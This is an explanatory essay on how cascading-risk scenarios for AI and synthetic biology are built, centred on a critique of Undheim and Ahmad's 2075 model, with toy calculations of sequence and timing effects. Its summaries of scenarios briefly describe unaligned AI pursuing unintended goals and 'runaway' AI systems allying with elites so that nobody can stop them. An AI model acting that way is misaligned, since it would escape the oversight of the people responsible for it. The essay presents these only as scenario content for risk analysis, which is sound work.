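# Cascading risk scenarios for AI and synthetic biology: how they are built and what they can tell policymakers

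## What is a cascade of AI and biotechnology failures?

A cascade is a chain of failures in which one failure causes another, makes it more likely or makes its harm worse. Power engineers and disaster planners have studied cascades for decades. A newer and much smaller literature considers whether failures in artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology could cascade. For example, an accident at a biological laboratory could do more damage because an AI system malfunctions during the response. Most of this literature's concepts come from older work on nuclear plants, electricity grids and volcanic ash. In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio*, Undheim and Ahmad (2024) call the combined risk under-studied and model the two technologies together up to 2075.

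### The technologies

Synthetic biology is the attempt to redesign or build biological systems for useful purposes. *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology* (Undheim, 2024) reviews 204 sources on the field and its governance. It lists better food production, new therapies and renewable energy among the field's aims, but also finds a good deal of hype and little production beyond the smallest scale. The messenger-RNA vaccines against COVID-19 are a familiar product of this kind of work, and manufacturers make their active molecule outside living cells.

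Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can help or harm people. Knowing how a disease spreads helps a health agency plan vaccinations, but it could also help someone spread the disease deliberately. That broad definition covers a large part of biology, so US policy has a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern", for work that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health on a broad scale. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, stress that this category is narrow, since scientists can do almost all biological research at minimal risk to society.

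General language models and biological AI models both matter here. A general language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, learns from a broad body of text, and a biologist might use one to summarise papers or proofread a grant application. A biological AI model learns from biological data, such as genetic sequences and protein structures, or can meaningfully manipulate such data. DeepMind's AlphaFold, the best-known example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its components. Biologists previously had to work out each shape with slow laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography, as Groff-Vindman, Trump and colleagues recount in *The convergence of AI and synthetic biology*.

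Language models and specialised biological design tools increasingly work together, with users reaching the design tool through a chatbot. When Pannu and colleagues wrote in 2025, however, the few published biosecurity studies mostly tested language models, and they knew of no published third-party assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. A chatbot's test results, whether reassuring or alarming, are therefore little evidence of the risks of a protein model.

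### Four dual-use failures

Undheim and Ahmad list four ways in which combining AI and biotechnology could go wrong: lab leaks, unaligned AI, terrorist scenarios and state-level weaponisation. They call these "dual risk failures", but "dual-use failure" is a clearer name for harm from a dual-use technology, however it happens. A lab leak is the accidental escape of biological material from the place meant to contain it. Unaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The other two are deliberate. Terrorists misuse a technology that others built, while a government that develops or uses biological or AI weapons has far greater resources and can work behind official secrecy.

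The list is useful, but its items are different kinds of things. A leak is an event, unalignment is a property that a system may have for years before it does any damage, and the last two items are defined by who acts. One incident can therefore fit under two headings. An accident inside a government weapons programme is both a laboratory leak and a product of state weaponisation, so a model with a separate entry for each could count it twice.

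### Four relations between failures

Two failures that happen close together are not necessarily a cascade. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2015) uses a three-part classification that goes back to *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001). In a cascading failure, a disruption in one infrastructure disables another. In an escalating failure, a disruption in one aggravates an independent disruption in another, usually by making it more severe or slower to repair. In a common-cause failure, both fail at once from the same outside cause. *What are cascading disasters?* (Alexander and Pescaroli, 2019) also mentions events that merely coincide, such as an earthquake during a spell of intense cold.

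The invented cases below pair an AI failure with a laboratory leak.

| Relation | Illustration | Had the AI failure not happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One triggers the other | An AI system that schedules a laboratory's maintenance wrongly cancels an inspection, and a leak follows from a fault the inspector would have found. | No leak |
| One worsens the other's harm | A leak occurs for unrelated reasons, and a health ministry's faulty AI forecasting tool delays the response. | The same leak, a smaller outbreak |
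| Both have a common cause | A budget cut removes the staff who test AI systems and the staff who inspect laboratories, and both kinds of accident follow. | The same leak, the same outbreak |
| They merely coincide | A chatbot gives thousands of people wrong tax advice in the week that a laboratory on another continent has a leak. | The same leak, the same outbreak |

Call the AI failure A and the leak B. If they merely coincide, they are independent, and the chance of both is the product of their individual chances. For example, if each has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a given year, the chance that both happen that year is 1 in 10,000. If A triggers B, or if both have a common cause such as a budget cut, B is more likely when A happens than when it doesn't. A record of past accidents may therefore look the same in these two cases, with failures bunched together. Only an intervention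 can distinguish them. Preventing A makes B less likely if A is the trigger, but has no effect on B if a budget cut causes both. If A worsens the harm from B, the chance of B may not change at all, but the two together do more damage than the sum of what each would have done alone.

Only triggering and worsening count as cascades here. Infrastructure engineers use "cascading" only for triggering and call worsening "escalating", which often causes confusion between the two literatures. Undheim and Ahmad also define cascading risks causally, as connected and overlapping risks that form "cumulative, co-causal chains of events". But their research question is how many *co-occurring* hazards it would take to put humanity on a path to extinction, and hazards can co-occur in every row of the table.

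One event can worsen an unrelated one if the same people have to deal with both. Undheim and Ahmad describe how a government spending its money and attention on recovery from one natural disaster or industrial accident is not watching for the next. The tax chatbot and the leak would be more than a coincidence if one emergency team had to handle both.

### From normal accidents to cascading disasters

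The idea that small failures can combine into a large one owes much to Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and published the book *Normal Accidents* in 1984. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* traces such accidents to two properties of a system, complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow. Coupling is tight when a process allows no delay, no change in the order of steps and little slack in supplies or staff. A dam, for example, is tightly coupled but has simple interactions. Interactions in a university are complex, but the coupling is loose because a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher.

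A system with both properties is prone to what Perrow called a normal accident. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) describes this as an accident in which everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and then spread. The Three Mile Island accident involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but the failures together caused more than half the reactor core to melt. Perrow called such accidents normal because the system's design makes them inescapable, though he thought they were rare. He did not count Fukushima as a normal accident, because the operating company had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. A laboratory leak that followed ignored warnings would not count either.

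Perrow put DNA in the complex and tightly coupled corner of his chart of risky systems, and his encyclopedia entry lists genetic engineering and software failures among the newer candidates. His later evidence counts against treating AI and biotechnology as a single large system of this kind. Many computers failed over the date when the year 2000 arrived, but the failures stayed isolated. Although years of repairs had helped and the world was on alert, Perrow still concluded that his theory suits single, hard-wired systems, which may be only loosely coupled to each other. A laboratory and a data centre are separate systems in this sense, so anyone who predicts a cascade from one to the other has to explain what connects them.

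He also thought it was hard for an accident to become a catastrophe. After the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, which killed at least 4,000 people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a comparable disaster, because other necessary conditions, such as a dangerous wind direction or a crowd of unwarned people nearby, were missing.

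Disaster researchers, by contrast, started from the connections between systems. In the 1980s, a group of them argued that an earthquake or flood only triggers a disaster, and that the root cause is the vulnerability of whatever it strikes. Alexander and Pescaroli apply this idea to a society that depends on networks. Where vulnerabilities overlap, a secondary effect can do more damage than the original event. The earthquake off Japan in March 2011 killed about 100 people, but the tsunami it set off killed at least 19,360, and the clean-up at the Fukushima nuclear plant may last half a century.

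The 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, shows the mechanism more plainly because the volcano did little of the damage directly. In April, ash drifted over Europe. Ash is dangerous to aircraft, so the authorities closed airspace, and civil aviation stopped at 70 per cent of Europe's airports for almost a week. Alexander and Pescaroli count 8.5 million stranded passengers, who overwhelmed hotels, trains and ferries. Bone marrow for transplants could not travel by air, and horticultural and agricultural businesses that rely on air freight suffered major losses. *The European air traffic management response to volcanic ash crises* estimates that more than 100,000 flights were cancelled, with losses of over US$1.8 billion for airlines alone.

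This event shows two of the four relations. The airports closed from a common cause, since no airport's closure brought about the next one. The growers' losses were a cascade, because flowers and vegetables went unsold when flights stopped. The coupling between ash and aviation was a human decision, so regulators could loosen it even though nobody could stop the volcano. *Volcanic Ash* (2021), the University of Reading's case study of its own research, reports that work on how ash disperses helped establish the need for the flight ban and then helped officials lift it in stages.

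Stergiopoulos and colleagues cite statistics compiled from media reports, in which large infrastructure cascades are more frequent than expected but rarely affect facilities four or five steps from the origin. Media reports probably miss some distant effects, and Alexander and Pescaroli say that many consequences of the ash cloud went largely unobserved. Even so, the finding is a reason to demand more evidence for a scenario that runs from an AI fault through a laboratory, a health system and an economy to the fall of a government than for a scenario with one link.

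### Scenario, forecast and simulation

A scenario is an if-then statement, such as "if air travel stops for three months, then these hospitals run short of these supplies." It doesn't specify how likely the condition is, and it can be useful even when the condition is unlikely. Alexander and Pescaroli want planners to work through a Europe without flights for months because Eyjafjallajökull erupted for 13 months in the 1820s, and because the exercise would show which services depend on aviation.

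A forecast gives the probability of an event, normally by a certain date. For example, a forecast might give an event a 2 per cent chance of happening by 2035. The forecaster's accuracy can then be checked against what happens, at least over many forecasts. A scenario cannot be checked in this way because its author never said that it would happen.

A simulation starts from stated conditions and applies rules step by step. Stergiopoulos and colleagues built one for infrastructure. Each link between two facilities has a worst-case impact, *I*, on a scale of 1 to 9, and a time, *T*, at which the impact reaches that level, on a ten-step scale. Until then the impact at step *t* grows by one of three rules:

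- slow: *I* to the power *t*/*T*
- linear: *I* × *t*/*T*
- rapid: *I* × the logarithm of *t* to base *T*

For a link that reaches its worst-case impact of 8 after two weeks (step 8), the impact at 12 hours (step 4) is 2.8 under the slow rule, 4 under the linear rule and 5.3 under the rapid rule. The choice of growth rule alone nearly doubles the result. The program then adjusts these values for the influence of neighbouring links. Although the arithmetic is exact, the results are no more reliable than the inputs, which are ratings from the operators' own risk assessments.

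A scenario becomes a simulation when someone supplies numbers and rules. To turn the simulation into a forecast, someone must also estimate how likely the starting conditions are and how far to trust the rules. Risk chains, which multiply the probabilities of successive steps, are one attempt to do this. Readers tend to overlook this last stage because a curve that runs to 2075 looks like a prediction, whatever its makers call it. Undheim and Ahmad say that they model if-then conditions and are not so much trying to predict the future. But one of their hypotheses, that events threatening human survival are "exceedingly rare", is a claim about frequency, which if-then runs cannot test.

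## How does the 2075 model combine runaway AI with synthetic biology?

Undheim and Ahmad present a simulation called the 2075 Cascading Risks Model (the 2075 model) in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*. They wrote five stories in which the world goes badly wrong by 2075, picked 19 published statistics to represent the state of the world, and extended the past trend of each statistic to 2075. Then they changed the growth rates to fit the stories. After that, they combined the stories with one another, which produced the run that joins runaway AI to synthetic biology. Undheim and Ahmad both worked at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which studies threats to human survival, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy helped fund the work.

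### Five stories

In the synthetic biology story, engineered compounds escape from a laboratory and spread into nature in a vulnerable part of the world, where they harm plants and drinking water. In 2067, there is a second leak from a "Mars lab" in Florida. The effects of both leaks are subtle and almost untraceable at first, and regional attempts to contain the problem fail.

In the runaway AI scenario, AI systems lack general intelligence for decades. By 2045 the world's 100 most powerful supercomputers all have quantum processors, and around 2050 AI systems ally with the social groups that funded them. After that, nobody can stop the AI systems because they have human allies. "Runaway" here means that the systems always act in partnership with an elite.

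The other three stories are about a new energy technology that causes a devastating blast after nearly thirty years of rapid growth, a climate disaster that leaves a fifth of the 2025 population alive, and a world war that begins in 2055 and brings on a nuclear winter. Undheim and Ahmad say the five stories reflect what experts and the public commonly assume are the most significant risks of the fairly near future.

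A companion survey gives some support for pairing AI with biology, but less for the 2075 date. Undheim (2023), in *Scenarios 2075*, reports that 145 experts had heightened concern about technology, particularly biotechnology and AI, and especially the two combined. But they did not consider 2075 a relevant time frame for human extinction, and their strong concern was about 2225 and beyond. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Stanford Cascading Risk Study* invited futurists, scientists, activists, students and executives, among others, to respond. People who accept such an invitation probably worry about catastrophe more than most, which makes their lack of strong concern about extinction by 2075 more informative. Their agreement that the stories' themes matter is weaker evidence, because the survey included summaries of the stories.

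### Nineteen indicators

To turn a story into numbers, Undheim and Ahmad identified one or two events in it, such as a leak or a war, that would drive the rest. They then looked for long-running statistics from outside sources. They wanted 64 indicators but settled for 19, because many had too little data and others overlapped too much.

| Group | Indicators (annual trend in brackets, where the paper lists one) |
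| --- | --- |
| Science and technology | Transistors per microprocessor (41%), connected devices (11%), cost of sequencing a human genome (−20%), submarine cables (16%), energy consumption (2%) |
| Governance | Index of geopolitical risk, armed conflicts involving states (2%), World Bank governance indicators (0.5%), military spending as a share of GDP (−0.7%) |
| Economy | Patent applications (4%), trade as a share of GDP (1%), world GDP (3.5%), industrial robots |
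| Society | Population (2%), migrants as a share of population (3%), human development index (1%) |
| Environment and health | Carbon dioxide concentration (0.4%), Living Planet Index of wildlife (−2%), share of adults who are obese (3%) |

These indicators represent six dimensions of society, since Undheim and Ahmad treat ecology and health separately. They rescaled the indicators from 0 to 1 and combined them into an index for each dimension, giving more weight to the indicators they considered important. GDP, the total output of the economy, has the highest weight in the economic index.

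The historical data typically cover 10 to 50 years, and the projections cover the next 50. A growth rate that is plausible for one decade may be absurd over five. At 41 per cent a year, the number of transistors on a microprocessor would be about 29 million times larger by 2075. Undheim and Ahmad concede that some of the rates look unrealistic, such as those for connected devices and the falling cost of genome sequencing. They say they adjusted the projections slightly but largely kept to the spirit of the original rates.

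None of the 19 indicators measures what AI systems can do or how often they malfunction. The closest ones count transistors and industrial robots. Synthetic biology has one dedicated indicator, "Carlson's curve", which here tracks the cost of sequencing a human genome and has little to do with how safely laboratories work. No indicator counts laboratories, accidents or containment failures. The modellers can therefore represent a leak only by changing certain growth rates themselves, starting in a year they choose.

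The indicator for "health security", adult obesity, is an even odder choice. An outbreak could kill millions of people without changing it much, and a famine would lower it, which a reader of the chart might mistake for better health. Undheim and Ahmad do warn that their indicators are inexact proxies. They also list health security among the measures they gave up when they shortened the wish list, so obesity may be what remained. Either way, the model's only health indicator would capture little of the harm that a biological disaster would do.

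### Shocks and recoveries

The model represents a story as a change in the compound annual growth rate, the steady yearly rate that would take a quantity from its starting value to its final one. A "high" shock changes this rate by 50 per cent, a "medium" shock by 30 per cent and a "low" shock by 0 to 10 per cent. For example, a high negative shock to GDP cuts growth from 3.5 to 1.75 per cent a year, so the economy still grows, but more slowly.

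The rule works poorly for measures that are already falling. The Living Planet Index falls by 2 per cent a year, so literally halving that rate would slow the loss of wildlife during an ecological disaster. Undheim and Ahmad presumably corrected for this, since they mention inverting one of the ecological curves.

The modellers based the shape of the recovery on the Great Depression, when real output in the United States fell by nearly 30 per cent. They assumed that a disaster's effects last about a decade and are most severe in the first five to seven years. In the model, trade recovers more slowly than GDP, as it did in the 1930s, when governments raised tariffs.

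| Scenario | Changes in growth rates | GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth and collapse | High boost 2030–50, high cut 2050–75 | Falls in 2050 and probably recovers by 2075 |
| Climate cataclysm | Medium cut 2040–75, high cut in 2055 | Suffers a drastic shock but recovers by 2075 |
| Runaway AI | High boost 2050–75 for most indicators, high cut for social ones | Rises steeply |
| Synthetic biology in the wild | Medium boost 2030–75 for science and technology, high cut 2040–75 for everything else except the economy | Stays at or above baseline |
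| World war | High cut 2055–75 | Drops 80% below its 2025 level by 2070 and barely regains that level by 2075 |

From these five runs, Undheim and Ahmad conclude that the world would recover within 25 years from even a deeply catastrophic single event, "as has historically been the case". In other words, the world can survive one disaster, and the danger lies in combinations. But the recovery follows from the modellers' own assumption that a slump lasts about ten years, which means it will be over within 25.

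The individual runs do little to support the claim. GDP never falls in the runaway AI and synthetic biology scenarios, so there is no recovery to observe. In the growth and collapse story, Undheim and Ahmad moved the disaster from 2071 to 2050 to see a collapse and a possible recovery. If they had kept the original date, the run would have ended four years into the slump.

The recoveries in the climate and war scenarios are hard to believe. If GDP returns even to its 2025 level in a world with a fifth of the people, each survivor must produce five times as much as the average person did in 2025, yet in the story they are short of food and have no clean water. In the war scenario, if GDP is at a fifth of its 2025 level in 2070 and returns to the 2025 level by 2075, it must grow by 38 per cent a year. Undheim and Ahmad describe those years as a time of governance collapse and severe stagflation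 (high inflation in a stagnant economy).

### The AI and synthetic biology run

When stories combine, growth in the indices turns negative instead of just slowing, and Undheim and Ahmad allow only a minimal rebound before 2075. In what they call the monster scenario, where the disasters of all five stories happen, they also multiply the downward effect by 1.1 to 1.3. This is an interaction multiplier, a factor by which a model increases harm when failures occur together. (In another passage they give the extra weight as 30 per cent.) The run with AI and synthetic biology has no such multiplier, so the model represents its cascade only by the switch to negative growth.

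In the model run, AI and synthetic biology are both growing fast by 2025, and each is advancing the other. Researchers solve puzzles about cancer, develop crops that can withstand a changed climate and start to repair biodiversity with engineered replacements, though they also deliver "means of effective population control". A laboratory leak in 2037 spirals out of control because AI has made the runaway biological process exponential.

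By 2050 scientists have achieved what Undheim and Ahmad call massive synergies between the two technologies. People increasingly live virtual lives and avoid the outdoors, where the climate is warming and species are dying out. They question how governments have responded to the leak and to the wider ecological disaster, and governance begins to break down. A second leak, in 2067, completes the ecological disaster. By 2075 synthetic compounds have contaminated nearly all of the Earth's ecosystem beyond recovery. Only a global elite can get drinking water, and everyone else is suffering and starting to succumb to disease. After growing fast for most of the fifty years, the economy shows signs of stagnating and can no longer support even a dwindling population.

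Undheim and Ahmad describe the matching chart in stronger terms than "stagnating". They write that growth is staggering at first, but that once the adverse effects appear, the decline is even steeper and hard to mitigate.

Undheim and Ahmad say only that AI made the biological process exponential, so in their scenario AI worsens the leak rather than triggering it. They do not explain how AI does this, and nothing in the calculation represents it. No term links an AI index to an ecological one, so a reader cannot use the model to test what would happen if AI made the leak only slightly worse or helped to contain it.

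It is also doubtful whether the AI in the combined story is *runaway*. It is a powerful research tool that makes an accident worse. The leak happens in 2037, while the partnership between AI systems and their backers in the AI story only begins around 2050 and plays no part in the combined story. Two of the four dual-use failures on Undheim and Ahmad's list, terrorism and state weaponisation, never appear in the run.

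Climate change also appears, although it belongs to another of the five stories. It drives people indoors, is partly to blame for the ecological disasters, and has already done much of the damage that the second leak completes. The run therefore combines at least three disasters, so readers cannot infer from the final ruin what AI and synthetic biology would do on their own.

The leak's effect on governance also reverses. In the scenario with synthetic biology alone, governance becomes strong after the first leak, which is plausible because disasters often bring stricter rules. In the combined run, the leak weakens governance. That is also plausible, but the modellers chose this change and did not derive it from anything.

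### When the first leak happens

The original story, which the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Extinction Scenarios for 2075* also presents, dates the first leak to 2047. So does the paper's description of the single scenario, which places the laboratory in Switzerland. But the paper's table of events dates the Swiss leak to 2037, and the combined run and the monster scenario also use 2037.

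The table also lists social panic and a food crisis from 2040 onwards. These dates fit a leak in 2037 but not one in 2047, because the leak is meant to cause the panic and would come seven years after it started.

Moving the leak by ten years can make a large difference when growth compounds. In a hypothetical example, an index starts at 100 in 2025, grows by 3.5 per cent a year until the leak and shrinks by 3.5 per cent a year afterwards. By 2075 it is at 39 if the leak happened in 2037 and at 79 if it happened in 2047. The published curves may be less sensitive to the date than this example, because the growth-rate cuts in the single synthetic biology scenario begin in 2040 whichever date is right.

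### How GDP can rise while the ecosystem fails

In the single synthetic biology scenario, the high negative shock applies to every group of indicators except the economy and science and technology, so GDP stays at or above its baseline. Undheim and Ahmad defend the exemption by arguing that new markets created by synthetic biology would offset losses from lockdowns, business closures and broken supply chains like those that followed COVID-19. They add that in this part of the model they "disregard the long term ecological implications".

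The story is about those implications. It ends with the Earth succumbing to synthetic compounds, yet the scenario's GDP curve looks like that of a prosperous half-century. Undheim and Ahmad remark that an extinction scenario in the narrative might be positive, or at least neutral, in purely economic terms. Another reading is that GDP is the wrong measure for this kind of disaster, at least when the modellers assume from the start that the disaster will not affect GDP.

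The paper is also slightly inconsistent about the exemption. The table of growth-rate changes exempts the economy from the shock for the whole period, but the text describes a medium economic impact from 2070 to 2075.

### What the change of sign does

An illustrative calculation, not taken from the 2075 model, shows how much the result of a combined run depends on the switch to negative growth. An index of 100 in 2025 that grows by 3.5 per cent a year, the model's trend for world GDP, reaches about 236 in 2050. Suppose that the trouble starts then.

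| Growth per year from 2050 | Index in 2075 |
| --- | --- |
| 3.5% (the trend continues) | 558 |
| 1.75% (growth halves, as in a high negative shock) | 365 |
| −3.5% (growth changes sign) | 97 |
| −4.55% (the fall is 30% steeper) | 74 |

The best and worst outcomes differ by 484 points. Halving the growth rate accounts for 193 of them, and changing its sign accounts for another 268. The multiplier of 1.3, which seems to represent interaction, adds only 23. With a multiplier of 1.1, the index would end at 89.

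The shocks in the single scenarios could not have produced a fall like this. Suppose two disasters strike in 2050 and each halves growth. If the second halves the growth left by the first, the economy grows by 0.875 per cent a year and the index reaches 294 in 2075. If the two cuts add up, growth stops and the index stays at 236. The economy shrinks in a combined run because Undheim and Ahmad added a rule that makes it shrink.

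The mismatch is larger for AI and synthetic biology. Runaway AI on its own gives most indicators a high *boost* from 2050, and the synthetic biology scenario exempts the economy. Together, those settings would make the economy grow by 5.25 per cent a year, taking the index to about 849. The late economic decline in the combined run is therefore inconsistent with both scenarios.

The decline is still plausible, since a poisoned ecosystem would surely wreck an economy sooner or later, and the combined scenario is more believable on this point than the single one. But the decline is an assumption fed into the model, not a result. The outcome also depends on which negative rate is used. At −1 per cent a year, the index ends at about 184, well above its 2025 level. The −3.5 per cent in the example is a placeholder, because the paper's table of growth-rate changes covers only the five single scenarios.

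Even the worst result in the table, an index of 74, is far from extinction. It means an economy about a quarter smaller than in 2025. Undheim and Ahmad write of a "path towards" extinction and acknowledge that none of their runs, including the monster scenario, reaches it immediately.

### Is the model conservative?

Undheim and Ahmad acknowledge many of these limits. They say the 19 indicators could not capture all the relevant interactions, and that they modelled the impact of every force on a single indicator, economic growth and decline. They did not follow the cascades link by link. They considered using complex-systems software but decided against it, mostly because its results are hard to interpret. They also call for future work that models deaths, which the 2075 model leaves out.

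In reply to the obvious criticism, they argue that all this makes the model conservative. They say real disasters would also do harm that economic growth doesn't measure, and that this harm would interact with the economic damage, making the true outcome far worse. They also say they included no "doomsday" factor and used only historical patterns of decline and recovery, adjusted for interaction. They suggest that a critic might, if anything, find this dangerously conservative.

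They have a point about the outcome measure. A model that counts money but not deaths will understate a biological disaster, and the exempted economy in the synthetic biology scenario is an extreme case.

The claim about historical patterns is much weaker. Undheim and Ahmad note that there was a sharp recovery from the Great Depression within a decade. They use that pattern for single disasters but allow almost no rebound for combined ones. They then report that most of the combined scenarios had no plausible path to recovery, and explain that the cascading nature of risks in their modelling "does not allow for that". This explanation accurately describes their assumption, so it is circular to present the lack of recovery as a finding.

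The Depression is also a strange template for a *single* disaster, because Undheim and Ahmad cite it as their modern example of cascading effects, in which banks failed, businesses and households went bankrupt and world trade collapsed. It would more naturally serve as evidence that economies can recover from a cascade. Undheim and Ahmad note that governments helped that recovery, and governments would presumably try to do so again. They also accept that mitigation could begin at any time and might avert the trajectories they describe, but the combined runs have almost no room for it.

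A historical test would help settle the matter. Between 1914 and 1945, the world went through two world wars, an influenza pandemic and the Great Depression. The test would start the model in 1914, apply the rule for combined disasters and compare its curves with what happened after 1945. A rule that permits almost no rebound would probably fit the postwar record poorly.

Undheim and Ahmad would rather expand the model to 10, 100 or 1,000 times as many indicators. That might fix the obesity problem but not the missing links, because a thousand separate trends contain no more information than 19 about how an AI failure would change the course of a leak. To add those links, the modellers would need at least a rough estimate of how much worse a given AI failure makes a given outbreak. The scenarios also have no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the AI and synthetic biology run is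 likely or nearly impossible.

### Later work

No other group appears to have published a critique of the 2075 model or reused it. The Stanford team planned a live exercise on similar themes, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Cascading Polycrisis Showdown 2040*. The organisers sought 25 people to spend seven hours in an emergency operations centre, with each hour representing a day. In the scenario, runaway AI, a severe pandemic, climate collapse, a world war and a stock market crash would all arrive within days of one another in 2040. The organisers do not seem to have published any results.

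A separate model from the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, represents interaction differently. *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5* (Homer-Dixon, 2025) summarises this model, which covers 11 global systems in 2040. The model is not a successor to the 2075 model and does not single out AI and synthetic biology. It uses cross-impact balance analysis, which starts from many judgements about how a given future state of one system would help or hinder each possible state of another. A computer then searches for combinations of states that support one another. These combinations are stable because the systems' influences on one another do not push any of them into a different state.

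The model has over 4 million possible combinations, which is consistent with 11 systems that each have four possible states. Only three combinations are highly stable. Homer-Dixon calls the largest "Illiberal Decline", a future of poverty, authoritarianism and violence. More than three million of the other combinations tend to drift towards it. "Mad Max" is a general collapse, and "Hope" is a small but very stable future with strong democracy and falling environmental damage.

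These results depend on judgement as much as Undheim and Ahmad's do, but each judgement concerns one link between systems, so a critic can replace it and check whether the three stable futures still result. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model* project aims to make this possible by giving other research groups an open base model to modify. Homer-Dixon infers that the stable futures are probable because they could persist, which the method does not support. The world starts from only one combination, and three million out of four million is a 75 per cent chance only if every combination is equally likely to be the starting point.

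## Do the order, timing and size of failures change the outcome?

Undheim and Ahmad write that the damage from failures in AI and synthetic biology, such as unaligned AI and laboratory leaks, would depend on the order of the failures, how close together they happen and how large they are. This claim is too vague to test until someone specifies which order is worse, by how much, and compared with what, even though it sounds obvious that order matters. For example, a country that loses its disease-forecasting system just before an outbreak is surely worse off than one that loses it just after.

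### Three testable claims

A fair test changes one thing at a time. Suppose that A is an AI failure and B is a laboratory leak.

- A sequence effect is the difference that it makes which failure comes first. To look for one, a modeller runs A and then B, swaps them, and keeps their sizes and the gap between them the same.
- A proximity effect is the difference that closeness in time makes. The modeller keeps the order and the sizes, and changes the gap from, say, two years to twenty.
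- A magnitude effect is the difference that the size of each failure makes. Nobody needs a model to learn that a larger leak does more harm. The claim worth testing is that a leak twice as large does *more than* twice the harm, perhaps because it fills the hospitals.

Whether the failures interact at all is a separate matter. If H(A) and H(B) are the harms that each would do alone, and H(A, B) is the harm they do together, the interaction is

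H(A, B) − H(A) − H(B)

One measure of the interaction between failures A and B is the harm they cause together, H(A, B), minus the sum of the harms each causes alone, H(A) + H(B). When this difference is zero, the harms add up. The interaction multiplier is the corresponding ratio, H(A, B) divided by H(A) + H(B), so a multiplier of 1 means no interaction. Modellers sometimes apply the multiplier to only one of the failures, which gives a smaller total.

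### Timing in a small model

The numbers in this example are invented. Two shocks each cause 20 points of harm on an arbitrary scale, and the remaining harm halves every five years. Harm peaks when the second shock arrives, at 20 points plus whatever remains of the first. If the gap is *g* years, the peak is

20 + 20 × 2^(−*g*/5)

When the shocks are two years apart, about 15 points of the first shock remain and the peak is about 35. When they are twenty years apart, only about 1 point remains and the peak is about 21.

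So far, the shocks' harms only add up. If the second shock comes two years after the first and does twice as much harm because the first is unhealed, the peak rises to about 55. The modeller also has to define "unhealed". One rule doubles the second shock's harm as long as at least half of the first shock's harm remains. Another adds harm in proportion to what remains.

| Gap in years | Harm left from the first shock | Peak with no interaction | Peak if the second shock doubles while at least half remains | Peak if the extra harm is proportional |
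| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 15.2 | 35.2 | 55.2 | 50.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 22.5 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the peak drops from 50 to about 30 as soon as the gap passes five years. Real recoveries are rarely that abrupt, so the proportional rule is probably more realistic.

The effect of the time between shocks depends on how quickly society recovers. Suppose two shocks, twenty years apart, each cause 20 units of harm. If harm halves every twenty years, the total peaks at 30. If harm never fades, the total reaches 40 however far apart the shocks are.

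If the two shocks don't interact, the gap between them also has no effect on total harm. Each shock adds about 144 point-years (one point of harm lasting one year), so together they add about 289, whether they are two years apart or twenty. The gap then matters only if the peak itself does damage, for example when there are more patients than hospital beds.

### Order in a small model

Suppose a failure in the public-health response adds 5 points of harm and multiplies any later biological harm by 1.5, while an outbreak adds 20 points. If the response fails before the outbreak, the total is 5 + (1.5 × 20) = 35. If the outbreak is over before the response fails, the total is 20 + 5 = 25. Without the multiplier, the total would be 25 in either order.

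The response failure has to come before the harm, but it can come after the outbreak starts. If the response fails when half the harm is done, the total is 10 + 15 + 5 = 30. Outbreaks can last for months or years, so a database that records only when each failure began could put this case in the wrong category.

The size of a sequence effect also depends on the time between failures. Suppose officials gradually repair the response, so that the extra 0.5 in the factor halves every five years. The total is then about 33 if the outbreak comes two years after the response failure and about 26 if it comes twenty years after. The sequence effect, which was 10 points without repair, falls to 8 in the first case and less than 1 in the second.

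An early failure can even reduce later harm, because a small outbreak might frighten a government into preparing. This happens in the 2075 model's synthetic biology story, where governance becomes strong after the first leak. If each outbreak cuts the harm of the next by a quarter, a 5-point outbreak followed by a 20-point one causes 20 points of harm in total, while the reverse order causes almost 24. Without evidence about how governments react, a modeller can't tell whether an early failure makes later ones worse or milder.

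### Expectations and results in the 2075 model

Undheim and Ahmad set out what they expected before they modelled the effects.

| Dimension | Expectation |
| --- | --- |
| Science and technology | Shocks do most harm early in the sequence, because the technology is new. Closeness in time matters less. |
| Governance and social dynamics | Consequences are less severe if someone addresses the problems early. |
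| Ecology | Harm depends heavily on closeness in time, since nature might otherwise recover. It is worrying only if it is enormous and irreversible. |
| Health | The three effects matter less, because health risks are less severe overall, "apart from the risk of death". |

The expectation about ecology is a claim about proximity, and it relies on the same mechanism as the small model of timing. The expectation about technology concerns an early failure, and the one about governance concerns early action. Both are plausible, but swapping the order of two disasters would test only the one about technology. For health, it is odd to set aside the risk of death, because it largely determines how severe an outbreak is.

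"Early" is also ambiguous, because moving a technology shock earlier changes both its date and its place in the sequence. The date matters even if no other shock happens, since in a model that compounds growth until 2075, a shock in 2030 has more time to do damage than one in 2060. A cleaner test of order would fix the two dates and swap the events.

The published results include no test of whether the order, timing or size of failures changes the outcome. Undheim and Ahmad say they experimented with sequence, proximity and magnitude in the run that combines climate change with AI, but they publish only one timeline for each of their four combined runs. The runs differ in the choice, number and timing of disasters, and the monster scenario also has its own multiplier. Because no two runs differ in only one respect, readers cannot attribute a difference between them to sequence, proximity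 or magnitude.

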